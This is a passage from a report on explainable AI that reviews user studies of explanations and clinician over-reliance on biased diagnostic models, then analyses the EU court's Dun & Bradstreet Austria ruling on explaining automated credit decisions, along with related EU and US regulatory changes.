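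The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the second gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### Over-reliance and biased models

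Following a model more closely helps only if the model is more accurate than the person. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the model's error on each image with the error in the clinician's first estimate. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved toward the model's estimate when it was more accurate, or didn't move toward it when it was less accurate. Over-reliance meant moving toward a less accurate estimate, and under-reliance meant not moving toward a more accurate one.

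By this measure, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it, so they would mostly have gained from trusting it more.

Furby and colleagues saw signs of the opposite problem. On the skin images where clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although the model was right about only 70% of the images in the study. When they did change concepts, they had agreed with its first diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree. But the clinicians may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

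The strongest test of over-reliance used deliberately biased models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

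| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Showing clinicians what the biased model relied on recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with that model, which Healthcare Dive reports was not a significant improvement. If explanations protected people from bad models, they should have reduced the harm much more.

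According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the fault was visible in the images, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs. To catch the error from the explanation, a clinician has to recognize that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then decide to distrust the prediction. The cases were written descriptions, so the trial doesn't measure how often this would happen at a bedside, where doctors can examine the patient and order more tests.

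### Why the results differ

These experiments used different people, tasks and models, so comparisons between them can only suggest which conditions matter.

Bogani and colleagues think concepts help most when people find the task difficult. People in the email study gave the highest confidence rating for 25% of their answers, compared with 12% in the bird study, so they presumably had less reason to look at the explanation. But unaided accuracy was nearly the same in both studies, and the bird concepts were clearer, so the two studies can't show whether difficulty or clarity made the difference.

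The model's accuracy relative to the user's probably matters as well. The fetal age model was so much more accurate than the clinicians that its estimate alone provided most of the available benefit. The email and bird models were right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than people without help. With models like these, users have more to gain from being able to tell which labels to reject. People who saw concepts did slightly better than either the model or the unaided group.

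The number of quantities shown also matters. People could easily anticipate the apartment model's predictions when they saw two coefficients, but not when they saw eight. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overwhelming people. Nicolson and colleagues removed small weights from their network so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. Many other designs return far more numbers than people could read at once.

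A short list is still of little use if people can't check it. A user can look at a photograph and see whether a sparrow has a striped chest. The ultrasound explanations were harder to verify. One sonographer complained about a highlighted region: "you cannot analyse that area with the naked eye". Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as the head, and none of these participants had used heat maps before. With the apartment model, anyone could count the bathrooms, but correcting the price also meant judging whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment was worth $350,000.

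The third apartment experiment suggests that people should form their own view before they see the model. This may become harder with regular use. In a pilot, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who saw two coefficients gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. Judging first also doesn't guarantee independence later. Two of the clinicians in the ultrasound study had judged the images alone at least a day before, but they agreed with the model on every image once they saw its estimates.

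Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for a judgement first, warning them about unusual cases and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them. They did not test hiding the internals, and Bogani and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that idea, since about a third of people never changed a concept even when the controls were on screen. Warnings have better support, but in the fourth apartment experiment the researchers already knew which apartments were odd. A real service would need a second model to find such cases, and users might be less careful with any it missed.

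## The EU court ruling on what a credit scorer must disclose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to some information about automated decisions that seriously affect them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how much a company has to tell them, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused to give her a contract, or to extend one, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

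CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrets it did not have to tell her anything more. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, the company claimed secrecy for its calculation method and exact data sources.

In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law. The company had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, which didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the company still told her nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough, so CK went to court.

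The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. Explaining the good score therefore could not account for the refusal. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

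In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A scoring company can therefore have made an automated decision even though the phone operator was the one that refused the contract.

### What counts as an explanation

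Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without human judgement and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 15 does not, and legal scholars disagreed about whether such a right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), whose paper was cited in the case, argued that it did not.

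The Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach an automated result. Another part of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The Court ruled that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. But a very short formula with a sentence of explanation might be acceptable, since people in the apartment experiments coped well with two coefficients, though not with eight.

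Before referring the case, the Vienna court had asked an expert what CK would need. The judgment answers only part of the expert's list directly:

| What the expert said CK should get | What the Court held |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
| The mathematical formula | Not sufficient by itself, and the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
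| The value she received for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | No specific ruling |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | No specific ruling, but other people's data must go to an authority or court first |

The third item is close to what this report calls contributions. The Court neither required nor ruled out disclosing them. It suggested instead that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is the idea behind a counterfactual explanation. The wording is permissive, so companies don't have to use this form, and a national court could decide that a particular case needs more.

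Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, proposed that the explanation should describe the criteria and their weighting. He also thought that CK should be able to verify a consistent causal link between the method and the result. The Court's final answer includes neither requirement in those words. Under a different part of Article 15, CK can check whether the company's data about her are correct. But the judgment gives her no equally clear way to check the explanation of her refusal, so she could still have to take the company's word that it is true.

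### Disputed secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula could easily qualify. The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets can limit what CK learns, but the company claiming secrecy doesn't decide whether the claim succeeds.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so giving them a formula doesn't make it public.

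Austrian law generally gave people no right of access where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance. The preamble to the GDPR also states that concern for trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts with trade secrets, since the company doesn't owe the applicant its algorithm. That seems right for a large model with many inputs, but it is less convincing for a simple one, because a few exact statements about how different data would change the result can be enough to reconstruct a linear model. Even a plain-language explanation of such a model might reveal a lender's trade secret, in which case the lender would have to submit the information to the authority.

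The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision in CK's favor and the Court's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna. If the authority withholds part of an explanation, the applicant has to trust that the authority has checked it.

### Which exposed quantities could serve

The Court didn't discuss particular types of model, so the consequences for design must be inferred. It held that the company must explain how it obtained the result of the actual assessment. The phrase "actually applied" is close to what researchers mean by faithful. A convincing explanation of a credit score doesn't meet the standard if the company reached the score in some other way. This mattered in CK's case because she had received an account of equal weighting that didn't fit the refusal.

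For the lender with the logistic classifier, a good explanation is easy to produce. Applicant D, with no years in the present job and two missed payments, had a logit of −1.5 and a refusal. The lender can change D's data and run the model again:

| D's data | Logit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | −1.5 | refused |
| One missed payment instead of two | −0.5 | refused |
| No missed payments | 0.5 | approved |
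| One year in the job, two missed payments | 0.5 | approved |

The lender could tell D that it used only these two facts, and that it would have approved the application with either no missed payments or one year in the job. D can understand this without knowing what a logit is. If D actually started the job a year ago, D can see that correcting this figure would reverse the decision, and can challenge it on that basis, as the right is meant to allow.

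The contributions would give the same information here, because each missed payment always lowers the logit by 1. They would not give it in models whose weights depend on the input, such as mesomorphic and B-cos networks, so a company using one should rerun it on the changed data before telling anyone how a change would have affected the result.

This method also works for a black box, so the ruling doesn't oblige companies to use models that are interpretable by design. But the choice of examples matters, because a lender could truthfully tell D that one missed payment instead of two would have made no difference, without mentioning that a year in the job would have changed the result. An authority can detect such omissions more easily when the model is interpretable.

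A column with a value of zero in TabNet's masks can still have influenced the result, so the masks don't reliably show which data the company used, as the Court asked. If a lender sees a zero for age and tells an applicant that it didn't use age, that could be false. Masks and attention weights also don't show whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant.

Concept scores have readable names, which is an advantage if the names are accurate. If a score called "stable employment" also carries information about the applicant's neighborhood, an explanation based on the name leaves out part of what the model used. A company may also have to disclose the scores themselves. The Court of Justice treated the company's credit profile of CK as something she could ask to see, and the same reasoning could well extend to a named applicant's "stable employment" score.

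Raw internals are the least suitable information to give an applicant. BERT's 79,872 activations for a short sentence are complete in a sense, but an applicant would learn even less from them than from a formula. The Advocate General would let companies volunteer technical details if they also explain them. Such details may be more useful to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs for its work. A company could give the applicant a short explanation and keep the weights, contributions and exact model version for the authority, which could use them to check that the explanation was true.

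### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment concerned Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the change.

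The Council of the European Union's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores a passage on the GDPR exception that lets companies automate decisions necessary for a contract. Under the draft, a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it, so lenders could rely on the exception more easily. The passage covers only when a company may automate a decision, and an applicant could still ask how the company reached it.

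The draft also discusses when a company may refuse an access request as abusive, such as when the person offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit. This could matter more for explanations, because people may not get one if companies can easily dismiss their requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute warns of weaker data protection for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The draft's new trade secret protections apply to a different law, the Data Act, and wouldn't change the balancing that the Court requires.

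None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The member states announced their joint position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and that negotiations with the member states will start only after that.

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, in Article 86. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a text agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act. The text covers AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments for new systems and the obligations for high-risk systems. It does not amend the GDPR, so it does not change the wording that the Court interpreted in CK's case.

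### Refusals of credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rulebook, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, Regulation B shapes how lenders communicate such decisions. The US duty is narrower than the EU right in that it covers only credit, while the GDPR covers many kinds of automated decisions.

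For applicant D, the specific reason might be the two missed payments. D could then dispute them if the record was wrong, and a rival lender would learn little about the model. But D wouldn't learn from this reason how the lender got from the data to the refusal, or that one year in the job would have led to approval despite both missed payments.

An amended Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The amendment narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group more. None of the three concerns the reasons a lender gives for a refusal. An applicant may still learn from those reasons that a lender relies on a neutral-looking rule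 with unequal effects, but can no longer use those effects alone to show a violation of Regulation B.
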